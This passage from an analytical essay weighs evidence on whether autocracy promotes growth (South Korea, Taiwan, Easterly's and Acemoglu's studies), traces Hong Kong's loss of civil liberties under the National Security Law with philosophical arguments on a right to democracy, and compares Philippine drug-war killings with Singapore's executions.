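Lee's side has better examples. In 1965 Park restored relations with Japan, the former colonial power, in return for $500 million in grants and loans, plus commercial credit. Huge crowds had protested against the deal in 1964, and he had used martial law to clear them from the streets. An elected government might well have given up. Under Yushin he also steered cheap credit into steel, ships and chemicals. The economist Nathan Lane found in *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025) that the favoured industries grew faster than others and kept their lead after the policy ended. But a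 government can subsidise shipyards without executing anyone, and elected governments in Japan had also directed credit to industry.

Repressing unions may also have helped growth by keeping exports cheap. If growth had depended on this, it should have slowed when the repression ended. In 1987, as the dictatorship was ending, South Korean workers held more than 3,000 strikes, up from fewer than 300 the year before. Wages rose steeply, but the economy still grew by an average of more than 8% a year over the next four years.

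Taiwan's land reform is the hardest case for Sen. The government capped rents in 1949 and made landlords sell most of their land from 1953, paying them in bonds and in shares of state companies. The Nationalist leaders came from the mainland and did not depend on the island's landlords for support, and the landlords had reason to fear resisting them after government troops killed thousands of Taiwanese in 1947. In much of democratic India, landowners had enough influence in state legislatures to weaken similar laws. Kerala's elected government did abolish tenancy, with a law that took effect in 1970, so democracy did not make land reform impossible, though it probably made it harder.

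### Picking the winners

Even a perfect account of how Park succeeded would be subject to selection bias, since people study him because he succeeded. Ferdinand Marcos, whom nobody cites in support of the Lee hypothesis, imposed martial law in the Philippines a few weeks before Park did in South Korea, promised discipline and development, and left the economy in ruins.

Suppose, for example, that half of 50 democracies grow at 1% a year and half at 3%, while among 50 autocracies, ten grow at 7%, thirty grow at 2%, and ten shrink by 3%. Both groups average 2%, but the ten fastest growers are all autocracies. A researcher who studied only those ten to explain rapid growth would find a strong leader in every case, even though regime type makes no difference to average growth.

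The ten worst performers are autocracies too. A country that chose autocracy without knowing which kind it would get would have a one in five chance of multiplying its income by about 7.6 over thirty years, and the same chance of losing 60% of it. The researcher confuses the chance that a fast grower is an autocracy, which is 100%, with the chance that an autocracy is a fast grower, which is 20%.

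In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) found much the same pattern in real data on 102 developing countries from 1960 to 2008. He counted a country as a big success if its income per person grew by more than 4% a year, and as a big failure if that income shrank by more than 0.5% a year.

| | Big failure | Neither | Big success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 |

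Nine of the ten successes were autocracies, but they made up only about 10% of the 89 autocracies. One of the 13 democracies succeeded, or about 8%. The sample of democracies is small, and Easterly's standard for democracy was strict enough to classify many countries with flawed elections as autocracies. Still, the table gives no reason to expect a new autocracy to succeed like Taiwan rather than join the ten failures.

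Failed autocracies are also easier to overlook. Easterly found that the *New York Times* published an average of about 42,000 articles on each successful autocracy over the period and about 5,700 on each failed one. Some of that gap reflects the size of countries such as China, but readers who judge by the examples that come to mind will still overrate autocracy.

A defender may say that a country should choose a good autocrat, a Park and not a Marcos. *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat*, a post from Easterly's research institute, NYU DRI, points out that calling autocrats benevolent when growth is high and malevolent when it is low only relabels the results.

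Growth is a poor measure of a leader's quality in any case. Using records of leaders in 150 countries going back to 1858, Easterly compared how much growth differed between leaders with how much it varied from year to year under the same leader. Differences between leaders accounted for 45% of the variation in autocracies and 55% in democracies, the reverse of what one would expect if autocrats mattered more. He then simulated growth rates in which leaders had no effect. The simulated autocrats still appeared to differ, because luck does not even out over a short term in office. The standard deviation between them was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 5.7 in the real data. Easterly and Pennings likewise concluded in *Shrinking dictators* that one can infer little about a leader's contribution from average growth during their tenure.

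Leaders do have some effect on growth. Jones and Olken (2003) studied leaders who died in office, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that growth changed after a leader's death, especially in autocracies. It tended to improve substantially once an autocrat was dead, which supports the view that autocrats affect growth but not that they help it. Easterly, using their data, found that about 65% of the gap between a country's growth and the world average in the five years after a death disappeared in the next five. Singapore outgrew the world by three or four percentage points a year for decades, a gap too large and lasting for such effects to explain.

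### What happens to income after democratisation

Another way to test the Lee hypothesis is to track growth when countries change regime. The best-known attempt, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

Dictatorships tend to fall during economic slumps, and some recovery would follow anyway, so a simple comparison of income before and after democratization would mislead. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore modelled the logarithm of each country's income per person as the sum of an effect of being a democracy, terms for the country's income in each of the previous four years, a fixed effect for the country, an effect for the year shared by all countries, and an error. The fixed effect accounts for lasting differences such as geography, and the past incomes account for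 the slump.

In their preferred version, democracy raises income by 0.787% in the first year. The weights on past income add up to 0.963, so most of each gain carries over into the next year and new gains add to it. The long-run effect is 0.787 divided by (1 − 0.963), or about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 7% to 35%. Most of the gain arrives within 25 years. They got similar answers when they reweighted the countries to make those that democratised comparable with those that did not, and when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict changes at home.

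All this assumes that countries about to democratise were not already heading for faster growth than others with the same recent incomes. That is a strong assumption, since a country may democratise and liberalise its economy for the same reason. The result is also sensitive to the sample. In VoxEU's *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, the economist Markus Eberhardt found that the estimates changed considerably when he dropped the countries with the fewest observations, and then the last years of data. When he let the effect differ between countries, the average long-run gain fell to about 10%. Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel Metrics*, corrected for statistical bias in the original method and estimated a larger gain.

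Even the full 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. That is worth having, but it is small compared with the gap in growth between South Korea and an ordinary poor country in the 1960s. Regime type was probably a minor part of what made South Korea exceptional.

The most direct challenge is *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2021), whose latest version (2025) reports that democracy has slowed growth since 2000. It estimates that a rise of one standard deviation in V-Dem's index of electoral democracy lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. Satellite measurements of light at night gave a similar result, so false statistics from autocracies cannot be the explanation. To separate cause from correlation, Narita predicted each country's level of democracy from historical facts, such as the death rate among European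 settlers in colonial times and whether its legal system came from Britain.

The method works only if those old facts affect recent growth through democracy alone, or if statistical corrections can deal with those that also affect it in other ways. Both conditions are doubtful, because colonial history also shaped schooling, trade and wealth. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Narita puts the gap in democracy between China and the United States at three standard deviations, which implies a difference in growth of 6.6 percentage points a year. That is nearly the whole actual difference, and leaves almost none of it to be explained by China starting much poorer and having more room to catch up. The finding also does not help Lee's case, since Narita sees no such pattern in the 1980s and 1990s.

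### Which autocracies do well

An average across all autocracies may be the wrong measure. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025, revised January 2026) reran the 2019 model with eight ways of classifying regimes, and autocracies had significantly lower incomes than democracies under five of them. The paper then separated personalist autocracies, where one person or a small clique holds power, from institutionalised ones, where a party or other body constrains the ruler. Wherever a penalty for autocracy appeared, it was concentrated in the personalist regimes. The institutionalised ones, among which the paper counts Singapore, grew about as fast as democracies.

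In the raw figures for 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. The weak point is the measurement of personalism, since the six indicators agree poorly with one another and only two of them showed a clear growth penalty. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, also object to a simple division into democracies and autocracies, but emphasise the economic costs of hybrid regimes, which mix features of both. Singapore is arguably both a hybrid and an institutionalised autocracy, so its success fits the finding on institutionalised autocracies better than the one on hybrids.

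In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) offer a theory of why some autocracies succeed. Every autocrat depends on a group of insiders, such as a party leadership or an officer corps, who could remove him. If they would keep power after removing him, they can threaten to do so when he governs badly, which gives him a reason to govern well. Otherwise they have to tolerate bad rule, as the insiders around Mobutu did in Zaire for three decades.

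This theory offers the debate's best argument for repression. Insiders feel safe replacing a bad leader when the opposition has little chance of taking over in the confusion, so excluding the opposition can improve government. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, autocracy does better than democracy when the two sides care a moderate amount about how the spoils are divided. Voters in a democracy then back their own side however well the other governs, so elections stop rewarding good policy. Democracy does better in most other conditions. The model measures only policies that benefit everyone, so it leaves out what happens to the people the insiders exclude.

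Besley and Kudamatsu also looked for successful autocracies. Among 313 regimes that lasted at least five years, the fastest-growing fifth contained 35 autocracies, including those of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. As one check, they subtracted each country's average growth from the regime's, in case the country would have grown under any government. This check was hard for East Asian regimes to pass because their countries grew steadily throughout. South Korea's regime of the 1980s did pass, but this was Chun's government, which democracy soon replaced.

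### Whether growth paid for rights

South Koreans won their rights through protest rather than receiving them automatically as the economy grew. In January 1987 the police tortured a student, Park Jong-chul, to death, and by June there were mass demonstrations in every large city. Chun's chosen successor conceded a direct presidential election. In Taiwan, opposition politicians founded a party in September 1986 although martial law forbade it. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had succeeded his father, let the party survive and ended martial law the next year. Voters first elected a president directly in 1996.

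Growth may have helped by producing the graduates and city workers who joined the protests. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that richer dictatorships were no more likely to democratise than poorer ones, although richer democracies were somewhat less likely to collapse. Singapore is richer than South Korea or Taiwan and has not democratised. On this evidence, people living under a developmental autocracy have little reason to expect further growth to bring them rights.

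Democracy did not end the growth either. Income per person in both countries is now about four times what it was in 1987. Growth has slowed since the boom years, as it usually does once a country catches up with the technology of richer ones.

The change in rights is much larger. Freedom House gave Taiwan 93 points out of 100, with 38 of 40 for political rights and 55 of 60 for civil liberties (Kao 2026, *Taiwan rated second freest country in Asia by Freedom House*). In Asia only Japan scored higher, and the United States scored 81. Freedom House did criticise Taiwan for protecting migrant workers poorly, a failing Taiwan shares with Singapore. South Korea has scored in the low eighties in recent years.

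Those rights were tested in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed the fence to get in and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the soldiers withdrew. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. By contrast, after Park sent tanks to the assembly in 1972, it did not meet again until he had rewritten the constitution.

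## Hong Kong: civil liberties without elections

Hong Kong in the last decades of British rule, which ended in 1997, is the clearest modern case of wide civil liberty under rulers the people could not remove. South Koreans and Taiwanese gained civil liberties and elections at about the same time, but Hong Kong never got full elections. A governor chosen in London ran the city, and residents could not vote directly for any member of its legislature until 1991, when they filled 18 of its 60 seats. Yet they could buy Communist and Nationalist newspapers at the same stall, mock the governor in print, and sue his government before independent judges, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London. In May 1989 about a million people marched in support of the students in Tiananmen Square, and from 1990 crowds held a candlelit vigil every June for those the Chinese army had killed.

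The killings in Beijing frightened Hong Kong, and in June 1991 its legislature passed the Bill of Rights Ordinance. The ordinance copied most of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights into local law and overrode earlier statutes that conflicted with it. Within months the Court of Appeal used it to strike down a rule that presumed anyone with more than half a gram of heroin to be a trafficker, a kind of presumption that Singapore's courts still apply. The ordinance included the covenant's right to vote, but its drafters added a section so that this right would not require Hong Kong to have an elected legislature.

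These liberties were newer and less complete than people tend to remember. The legal historian Michael Ng argues in *Political Censorship in British Hong Kong* (2022) that officials censored newspapers, schools and films for most of the colony's history and relented only towards the end. In 1922 the colonial legislature passed the Emergency Regulations Ordinance in a single day to break a seamen's strike. The ordinance lets the government make "any regulations whatsoever" in an emergency. During the riots of 1967, in which 51 people died, the government suspended three leftist newspapers and detained more than 50 people without trial. It repealed or softened many of its powers in the 1980s and 1990s but kept the emergency ordinance and the crime of sedition.

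Colonial Hong Kong was also an unusual autocracy because its governor answered to ministers who answered to British voters. If police beat a man in a Kowloon cell, he could not vote against anyone responsible, but a member of Parliament might raise his case in London. British democracy therefore accounted for some of the colonial government's restraint.

### Two changes of mind

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that for 50 years from 1997 Hong Kong would have its own courts and laws, along with freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and other rights. China made similar promises in the Basic Law, the city's constitution, which also named universal suffrage as the "ultimate aim".

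The change of ruler did less harm than many had feared. The new authorities restored the police's power to forbid marches, but newspapers still attacked the government and the vigils continued. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill. A party allied with the government then withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill.

In 2019 the government proposed to allow the extradition of suspects to mainland China. Organisers estimated that nearly two million people, in a city of 7.5 million, joined one of the marches against the proposal. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets, some protesters threw petrol bombs, and a cleaner died after a brick hit him. The government withdrew the bill in September, but by then the protesters also wanted universal suffrage and an inquiry into the police. In October the government used the 1922 Emergency Regulations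 Ordinance to ban face masks. The next month 71% of voters turned out for elections to the district councils, which had little power, and pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 councils.

On 30 June 2020 a committee of China's national legislature bypassed Hong Kong's own legislature and passed a National Security Law for the city. The public saw the text only when it took effect that night. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison. The chief executive, who heads the city's government, picks the judges who may hear such cases, and the justice secretary can dispense with a jury. Defendants usually wait for trial in jail. Beijing's drafters included a promise to respect the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but in February 2021 Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal held that it had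 no power to strike down any part of the law for breaching those rights.

In 2021 Beijing rewrote the electoral system as well. According to the UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), the public now elects 20 of the legislature's 90 members, and candidates cannot go to court if the vetting committee rejects them. John Lee, the chief executive, was the only candidate for his post in 2022. In March 2024 the restructured legislature took 11 days to pass a second security law, the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance. The ordinance raised the maximum sentence for sedition from two years to seven, or ten if a foreign force is involved. It also lets police hold a suspect for up to 16 days without charge if a magistrate agrees. That September a court jailed a man for 14 months for wearing a T-shirt with a slogan from the 2019 protests.

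By early April 2026, police had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, and courts had convicted 180 of the 208 people charged. The figures come from China's Ministry of State Security and were reported by the mainland-backed news agency 香港中通社 in *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026). The arrests amount to about one resident in 19,000, and officials have always maintained that the law targets a tiny minority. But the number of arrests is a poor guide to how many people have lost a freedom, because closing a newspaper may involve ten arrests but deprives every reader of the paper. Hong Kong's largest pro-democracy party, the Democratic Party, voted to disband in December 2025, a week after an election in which no pro-democracy candidate stood.

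A fire in Tai Po district killed at least 168 people in November 2025. Within days, according to the UK government, police arrested a student on suspicion of sedition after he handed out flyers whose demands included an independent inquiry. Three days later, John Lee announced a judge-led review. The government evidently thought the fire needed investigating, yet it treated a public demand for an inquiry as a possible crime.

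### The 47 democrats and Jimmy Lai

In July 2020 about 600,000 people voted in an unofficial primary to choose pro-democracy candidates for the legislature. The organisers hoped to win a majority and vote down the government's budget. Under the Basic Law, if the legislature rejects the budget, the chief executive may dissolve the legislature, but must resign if the new legislature rejects the budget too. Prosecutors charged 47 of the organisers and candidates with conspiracy to commit subversion.

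Three judges, sitting without a jury, accepted the prosecution's case and held that legislators who meant to veto any budget, whatever its merits, would be abusing their powers in order to paralyse the government, and that this could be subversion even without force. The complaint has some merit, since a legislature that rejects every budget does make a city hard to run. But parliaments have long refused money to governments in order to check them, and the Basic Law sets out what should happen when Hong Kong's legislature does so. Voters could also have voted the democrats out if they disliked the result.

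The court acquitted two of the 47 and sentenced the other 45 to terms ranging from four years and two months to ten years, according to 香港中通社's *香港“35+顛覆案”11人申終極上訴許可 下周頒布決定* (2026). In February 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed all the appeals, including the prosecution's appeal against one of the acquittals. That August it allowed 11 of those convicted to take their case to the Court of Final Appeal. The blogger biglychee was not hopeful in *In the courts* (2026), noting that that court had already upheld a ban on urging people to boycott elections, and that Beijing can override its judgments by issuing an "interpretation" of the security law.

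Joshua Wong, the best known of the 45, was due for release in January 2027, but in November 2026 he was sentenced to another ten years after pleading guilty to conspiring to collude with foreign forces. He has appealed. ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026) also reports that some months earlier a court sentenced three former organisers of the Tiananmen vigils. Their group had held the vigils in the same park under British rule and for more than twenty years under Chinese rule.

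Jimmy Lai founded *Apple Daily*, the most popular newspaper opposing Beijing. In June 2021 about 500 police officers searched its offices, the government froze its accounts, and the paper closed a week later. In December 2025 judges convicted Lai on two counts of conspiracy to collude with foreign forces, mainly by seeking American sanctions, and one of conspiracy to publish seditious material. The sedition charge was based on a colonial-era law. Lai, who was 78, received 20 years in prison, and former colleagues received between six and ten (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Jimmy Lai sentenced to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

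Hong Kong's Information Services Department stressed in December 2026 that Lai had chosen not to appeal. The government is also trying to confiscate more than HK$120 million in assets linked to him, which it says would cut off money for crimes against national security (The Straits Times, *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets*, 2026). His lawyer argued that this would be an extra punishment rather than prevention, and the judges put off their ruling by up to six months (The News International, *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed*, 2026).

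Hong Kong's government argues that the laws restored order (HKSAR Government, 2026). It also argues, correctly, that free speech is not absolute anywhere and that the covenant permits restrictions for national security. A government facing petrol bombs may arrest the people who throw them, and it may reasonably resent a publisher who asks a foreign power to punish it. But ordinary criminal law already covered arson, and neither the primary nor *Apple Daily*'s editorials involved arson.

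### Still 24th

Hong Kong still ranked 24th in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, ahead of the United States. The HKSAR Government (2025) welcomed the score of 0.72 as unchanged, but the city had scored 0.76 in the 2020 edition, published before the security law. Its score fell by about 0.04 as it lost its opposition parties, its largest critical newspaper and its competitive elections.

The weighting explains much of this, because fundamental rights are only one factor in eight. Even a fall of 0.3 in a place's rights score would lower its overall score by less than 0.04, and gains elsewhere can offset some of that. Hong Kong's Information Services Department reported that the city rose to seventh in the world for order and security in 2026, and credited the security laws. If that is right, the laws that damaged one part of the score improved another. Even so, The Star's *Hong Kong ranks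 24th in global rule of law index* (2026) reports that the overall score fell slightly. The comparison with the United States partly reflects American weakness, since the World Justice Project ranked the country only 36th for constraints on government powers in 2025.

The index does reflect real legal protections, though. A tenant with a grievance against a landlord can still expect an honest judge in Hong Kong, and a shopkeeper does not have to bribe the police. The UK government, a severe critic, lists several court decisions from 2025 that the authorities would not have wanted. A jury acquitted all seven defendants in a trial over an alleged terrorist conspiracy. The High Court ruled that transgender people may use the public toilets of their affirmed gender, and sided with a lesbian couple who wanted both their names on their son's birth certificate.

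So most residents, on most days, live under the rule of law. The index reflects this fairly well but is a bad guide to what happens to someone who tries to replace the government. Green Bean Media's *Two Hong Kongs in competitiveness and rule of law rankings* reported that an official told the public the 24th place "fully demonstrates" the state of the city's rule of law, but this overstates what the ranking shows.

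### Whether the missing vote is itself a violation

Colonial Hong Kong raises the question of whether a government that beats nobody and censors little still violates its people's rights by not letting them vote. Singapore raises it less sharply because it holds regular elections.

The American philosopher John Rawls thought a society might respect human rights without being a democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold high office there, but people of other faiths worship without fear, and the government respects human rights. Rawls's short list of these rights included life, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some freedom of conscience, personal property and the like treatment of like cases. The people of Kazanistan have no equal vote, but the government must consult bodies that represent the groups they belong to,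 listen to dissent and give dissenters a serious answer. Rawls called such a society "decent" and thought liberal democracies should treat it as an equal, without pressing it to become liberal.

Rawls had another category, "benevolent absolutism", for states that honour human rights but give their people no meaningful role in political decisions. He held that such states have a right to defend themselves if attacked, but he did not count them as well-ordered societies.

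Colonial Hong Kong is hard to place in Rawls's scheme, but it was closer to a benevolent absolutism than to Kazanistan. *Administrative Absorption of Politics in Hong Kong* (1975), by the sociologist Ambrose King, describes how the British drew local leaders into councils and advisory committees, a system a little like Kazanistan's. But the government chose its own advisers, largely from business and the professions, and factory workers had no body to represent them. Rawls was unusually tolerant of states without elections, but he did not think that good treatment made up for having no say. He therefore ranks Kazanistan, whose people take part in decisions, above a benevolent absolutism, even though a resident of Hong Kong in 1990 had much more freedom of speech than he requires of Kazanistan and faced no religious bar to office.

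Joshua Cohen's *Is There a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006) argues that there is no such right. Cohen believes that justice requires democracy everywhere, because people are equals and should have an equal say. But he takes human rights to be a less demanding standard, one that people from very different moral and religious traditions could all accept. He thinks they require a government to treat everyone as a member of society whose interests count. It must have some process that represents the variety of interests and opinions, allow dissent and appeal, and justify its decisions in public. A tradition that does not regard people as political equals could accept all of this. On Cohen's view, a country without equal votes is unjust, but it does not violate human rights for that reason alone.

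Cohen wants to leave room for societies with their own ideas about authority. That is a reasonable concern about Kazanistan, but Hong Kong's people lacked the vote because London and then Beijing refused their repeated requests for it, not because their tradition had taught them to do without it. Respect for their own ideas would have favoured giving them the vote. Today's Hong Kong also falls short of Cohen's less demanding standard, which includes a secure right to dissent.

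Thomas Christiano defends the opposite conclusion in *An Instrumental Argument for a Human Right to Democracy* (2011), without assuming that everyone accepts political equality. He starts from rights that hardly anyone disputes, such as those against torture, political killing and arbitrary imprisonment. Statistical studies have found that governments commit far fewer of these abuses where several parties compete freely for power. The effect has a threshold, so a half-open regime is not much safer than a closed one. Christiano argues that if democracy is normally necessary to protect such important rights, people have a right to democracy as well. A government that withholds it wrongs its people by exposing them to danger, even if it never tortures anyone.

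Colonial Hong Kong does not refute Christiano's argument, which, like the rights-based argument for democratic AI stewards, is about how regimes perform on average. But a particular government's record may be better evidence of how it will treat people's rights than its regime type. Christiano can reply that past good behaviour is weak evidence of future safety, and Hong Kong's later history supports him. But then the wrong in withholding the vote depends on how insecure people's other rights are without it.

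Cohen and Christiano would agree that Hong Kong's people deserved the vote. They disagree about whether its absence gave outsiders grounds to complain of a human rights violation. Cohen seems right that denying people the vote differs in kind from beating them, though Christiano also seems right that the vote is more than a luxury.

### Liberties on loan

The other question is whether the liberties Hong Kong residents had in 1990 were rights at all, since the governor or the British Parliament could have withdrawn them.

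In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that the question of who governs me is "logically distinct" from the question of how far government interferes with me. He thought self-government was on the whole the better guarantee of liberty, but that a democracy could take away many liberties that a "liberal-minded despot" might allow. Colonial Hong Kong is close to the case he had in mind. A printer in Kowloon could print things that would have put a printer in Guangzhou in prison, and a useful theory of freedom has to account for that difference.

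John Stuart Mill attacked the idea of the good despot in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). His main complaint was that people become passive when someone else manages all their affairs. Hong Kong does not support this claim very well, since its residents built businesses, newspapers, charities and eventually an enormous protest movement.

Mill's other argument fits the city much better. If a good despot allows a free press and open discussion, people will form opinions about public affairs, and sooner or later most of them will disagree with him. He must then give way, and so begin to turn into a constitutional monarch, or else suppress the opposition or live with a permanent quarrel with his people. Hong Kong's government gave way in 2003. In 2019 it gave way on the extradition bill, but the protesters now wanted the vote, which Beijing would not concede, and suppression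 followed. If Mill is right, liberal autocracy tends to be unstable, because the liberties lead people to make demands that the autocracy cannot meet. Colonial Hong Kong lasted as long as it did partly because many residents were refugees from the mainland who preferred British rule to the likely alternative.

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue distinguished between enjoying something and having a right to it. He argued that a right gives a person grounds to demand that society guarantee the thing against the usual threats. A kind ruler can give people safety and food, but if they have no means of resisting when he stops, they never had a right to either. Shue concluded that effective participation in the decisions that control people's safety and subsistence is a basic right, since no other right is secure without it.

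Shue's argument for participation does not establish a need for voting. The marchers of 2003 could not vote for the chief executive, but they could march, publish, go to court and influence a partly elected legislature, and these methods worked. For a time, Hong Kong's people had a social guarantee of sorts without full elections. It failed when they faced a government in Beijing that they could not influence by any of these methods.

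Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, goes further than Shue. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you as they please. A gentle master's slave is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could give one and the slave has to keep him happy. On this view Hong Kong's people were unfree in both 1996 and 2026, even though they could read *Apple Daily* in 1996 and no longer could in 2026. Pettit would add that actual interference makes domination worse. Still, it seems more accurate to say that they were free in 1996 but their freedom was insecure.

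Pettit's standard is also hard for any state to meet. Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that in every society, some large enough group could unite to dominate the rest. If that possibility alone makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's defenders can answer that good institutions make such a coalition difficult to form, but how difficult is a matter of degree.

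This is the reason to assess the security of rights separately. Security depends on how many people would have to change their minds before a right disappeared, how quickly they could act, and whether those who stood to lose could lawfully stop them. Most rights in Hong Kong survived the change of ruler in 1997 but were lost in 2020, when the ruler changed its mind and one committee passed a single law within a few weeks.

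### Majorities, courts and a treaty

Elected governments withdraw rights too. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps, and the Supreme Court upheld their removal from the west coast. In August 2019, during Hong Kong's protests, India's elected government abolished the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, detained thousands of people there, including three former chief ministers, and cut off the internet for months. The case closely resembles Hong Kong's, and the Indian government's election did not make its measures gentler. Kashmiris could vote, but they were too few to influence the national government. A fully elected legislature in Hong Kong would also have had too little influence over Beijing, so the city's history does not prove that local elections would have protected its civil liberties.

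The HKSAR Government itself makes this kind of reply. It points out that by June 2026 British police had arrested nearly 4,000 people under national security and counter-terrorism laws, mostly over demonstrations in support of a banned organisation. That is ten times Hong Kong's total since 2020, in a country with about nine times the population. The point is fair, but the penalties are very different. Showing support for a banned group in Britain usually carries at most six months in prison. In February 2026 the High Court in London also ruled the ban on the group, Palestine Action, unlawful, though it left the ban in force while the government appealed. Hong Kong's judges cannot review the National Security Law in this way.

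Independent courts can protect people well against officials, and even against a legislature, as long as the ruler chooses to obey them. Hong Kong's excellent courts were the best evidence that rights can be secure without elections, but Beijing could overrule them, and did so as early as 1999. That year the Court of Final Appeal held that many mainland-born children of residents could live in the city, and within months Beijing reinterpreted the Basic Law at the Hong Kong government's request. In 2022 the court allowed Jimmy Lai to hire a British barrister. Beijing then issued an interpretation of the security law that gave the decision to the chief executive and a security committee, and the barrister never appeared at the trial.

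The Joint Declaration was supposed to constrain the person at the top. It is a binding treaty that Britain and China registered with the United Nations. But they gave no court the power to rule on breaches, neither country can compel the other to act on one, and the joint body that discussed the treaty's implementation closed on 1 January 2000. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it a historical document without practical significance. The Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK’s Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) states China's current position that the treaty was essentially about its recovery of sovereignty and gives Britain no right to interfere. British ministers consider China to be in "an ongoing state of non-compliance", according to the UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026).

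The treaty may have delayed the loss of Hong Kong's liberties. The city kept most of them for 23 of the promised 50 years, and breaking a treaty does some harm even to a great power. But China had other reasons for restraint. The city's economy was about 18% of the size of the mainland's in 1997 and less than 3% in 2020, so Beijing had much less to lose by the time it acted.

Other treaties have done better. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland, and Britain changed the law the next year. The European Convention on Human Rights has its own court, and most of the governments that obey the convention also face voters and judges at home.

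In the end, Britain could offer Hong Kong people a way out. Since 2021 it has let those with British National (Overseas) status, which they could obtain only before the handover, settle in Britain with their families. More than 150,000 people have moved there, and ministers widened the scheme after Lai's sentence. The treaty did not require this, and a later British government could close the scheme to new applicants.

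## The Philippines beside Singapore: a democracy with more killings

Between 2016 and 2022, Philippine police under an elected president killed thousands of drug suspects, and most voters approved. Nothing comparable has happened in independent Singapore. The autocracy has a much better record on the right not to be killed by the state without a trial.

### How the drug war worked

Rodrigo Duterte had been mayor of the southern city of Davao for more than twenty years when he ran for president in 2016. Human rights groups had long linked him to a death squad there. He campaigned on a promise to kill huge numbers of criminals and won with 39% of the vote.

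The police issued their plan, Project Double Barrel, the day after he took office. One part dealt with important traffickers, and the other with everyone else, using lists of suspected users and dealers that village officials helped to compile. Police visited the people on the lists and urged them to surrender, a practice called *tokhang*, from the Visayan words for "knock" and "plead". More than a million people surrendered.

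Suspects then died in two main ways. Police shot some in "buy-busts", in which an undercover officer posed as a customer, and usually reported that the suspect had pulled a gun and fought back. Masked gunmen, often two on a motorcycle, shot others, and the police rarely identified them.

The police claim of self-defence is hard to believe. Reuters examined 51 police shootings in 2016 and found that officers had killed 100 suspects and wounded three, whereas in most gunfights the wounded outnumber the dead. In August 2017 police said that Kian delos Santos, a 17-year-old student, had fired at them. A security camera had filmed officers dragging him away shortly before he died, and a court convicted three officers of his murder the next year.

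Philippine law enforcement agencies acknowledge 6,252 deaths, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial* (2026). That figure covers deaths in police operations but not killings by the masked gunmen. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) put the total at up to 30,000 over a longer period. Even the official figure is higher than the 3,257 killings that the historian Alfred McCoy attributed to the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos, though both are probably undercounts.

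### Why voters approved

A December 2016 survey by the polling institute Social Weather Stations found that 85% of Filipinos were satisfied with the campaign against drugs, but 78% worried that they or someone they knew would become a victim of an extrajudicial killing. Most also said that the police should take suspects alive. Fear may have made some people reluctant to criticise the campaign to an interviewer, but it does not explain the result of the 2019 Senate election, held by secret ballot, in which the main opposition slate won none of the 12 seats at stake.

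These answers are less contradictory than they look. Philippine courts can take years to finish a case, and someone who lives next to a drug den may want it gone, dislike how the police get rid of it, and still prefer that to no action. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, reviewed the research in *Democracy as a security asset* (2026). It found strong evidence that people who feel unsafe become more willing to accept strong leaders and limits on civil liberties.

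It also matters who the victims are. *Why voters (sometimes) punish repression* (2025) starts from the expectation that voters will punish candidates who advocate repressing the voters' own group. Most of those who died in the drug war were poor men from city slums whose neighbours already regarded them as addicts. As with the famine in southern Sudan, most voters did not identify with the victims, so an elected government had little to fear from their deaths.

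### Hangings and shootings

Singapore also punishes drug crimes harshly. In 2025 it hanged 17 people, its most in two decades, or about 0.3 per 100,000 residents. The Philippine police's own count of drug-war killings under Duterte comes to about 1 per 100,000 a year, three or four times that rate. The gap would be far wider with the prosecutors' upper estimate, or in comparison with 2020 and 2021, when Singapore hanged nobody.

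The Philippines has had no death penalty since 2006. Duterte wanted to restore it, and the lower house passed a bill to do so in 2017, but the Senate did not. Philippine law therefore protected a drug dealer's life better than Singapore's did, but in practice an accused trafficker in Singapore gets a lawyer, a trial and an appeal, while a man on a village list in Manila might get none of these. Singapore also treats users differently from traffickers. It does not execute people for drug use, but the director of its narcotics bureau can send a user to a rehabilitation centre for up to four years without a trial, which is a serious loss of liberty.

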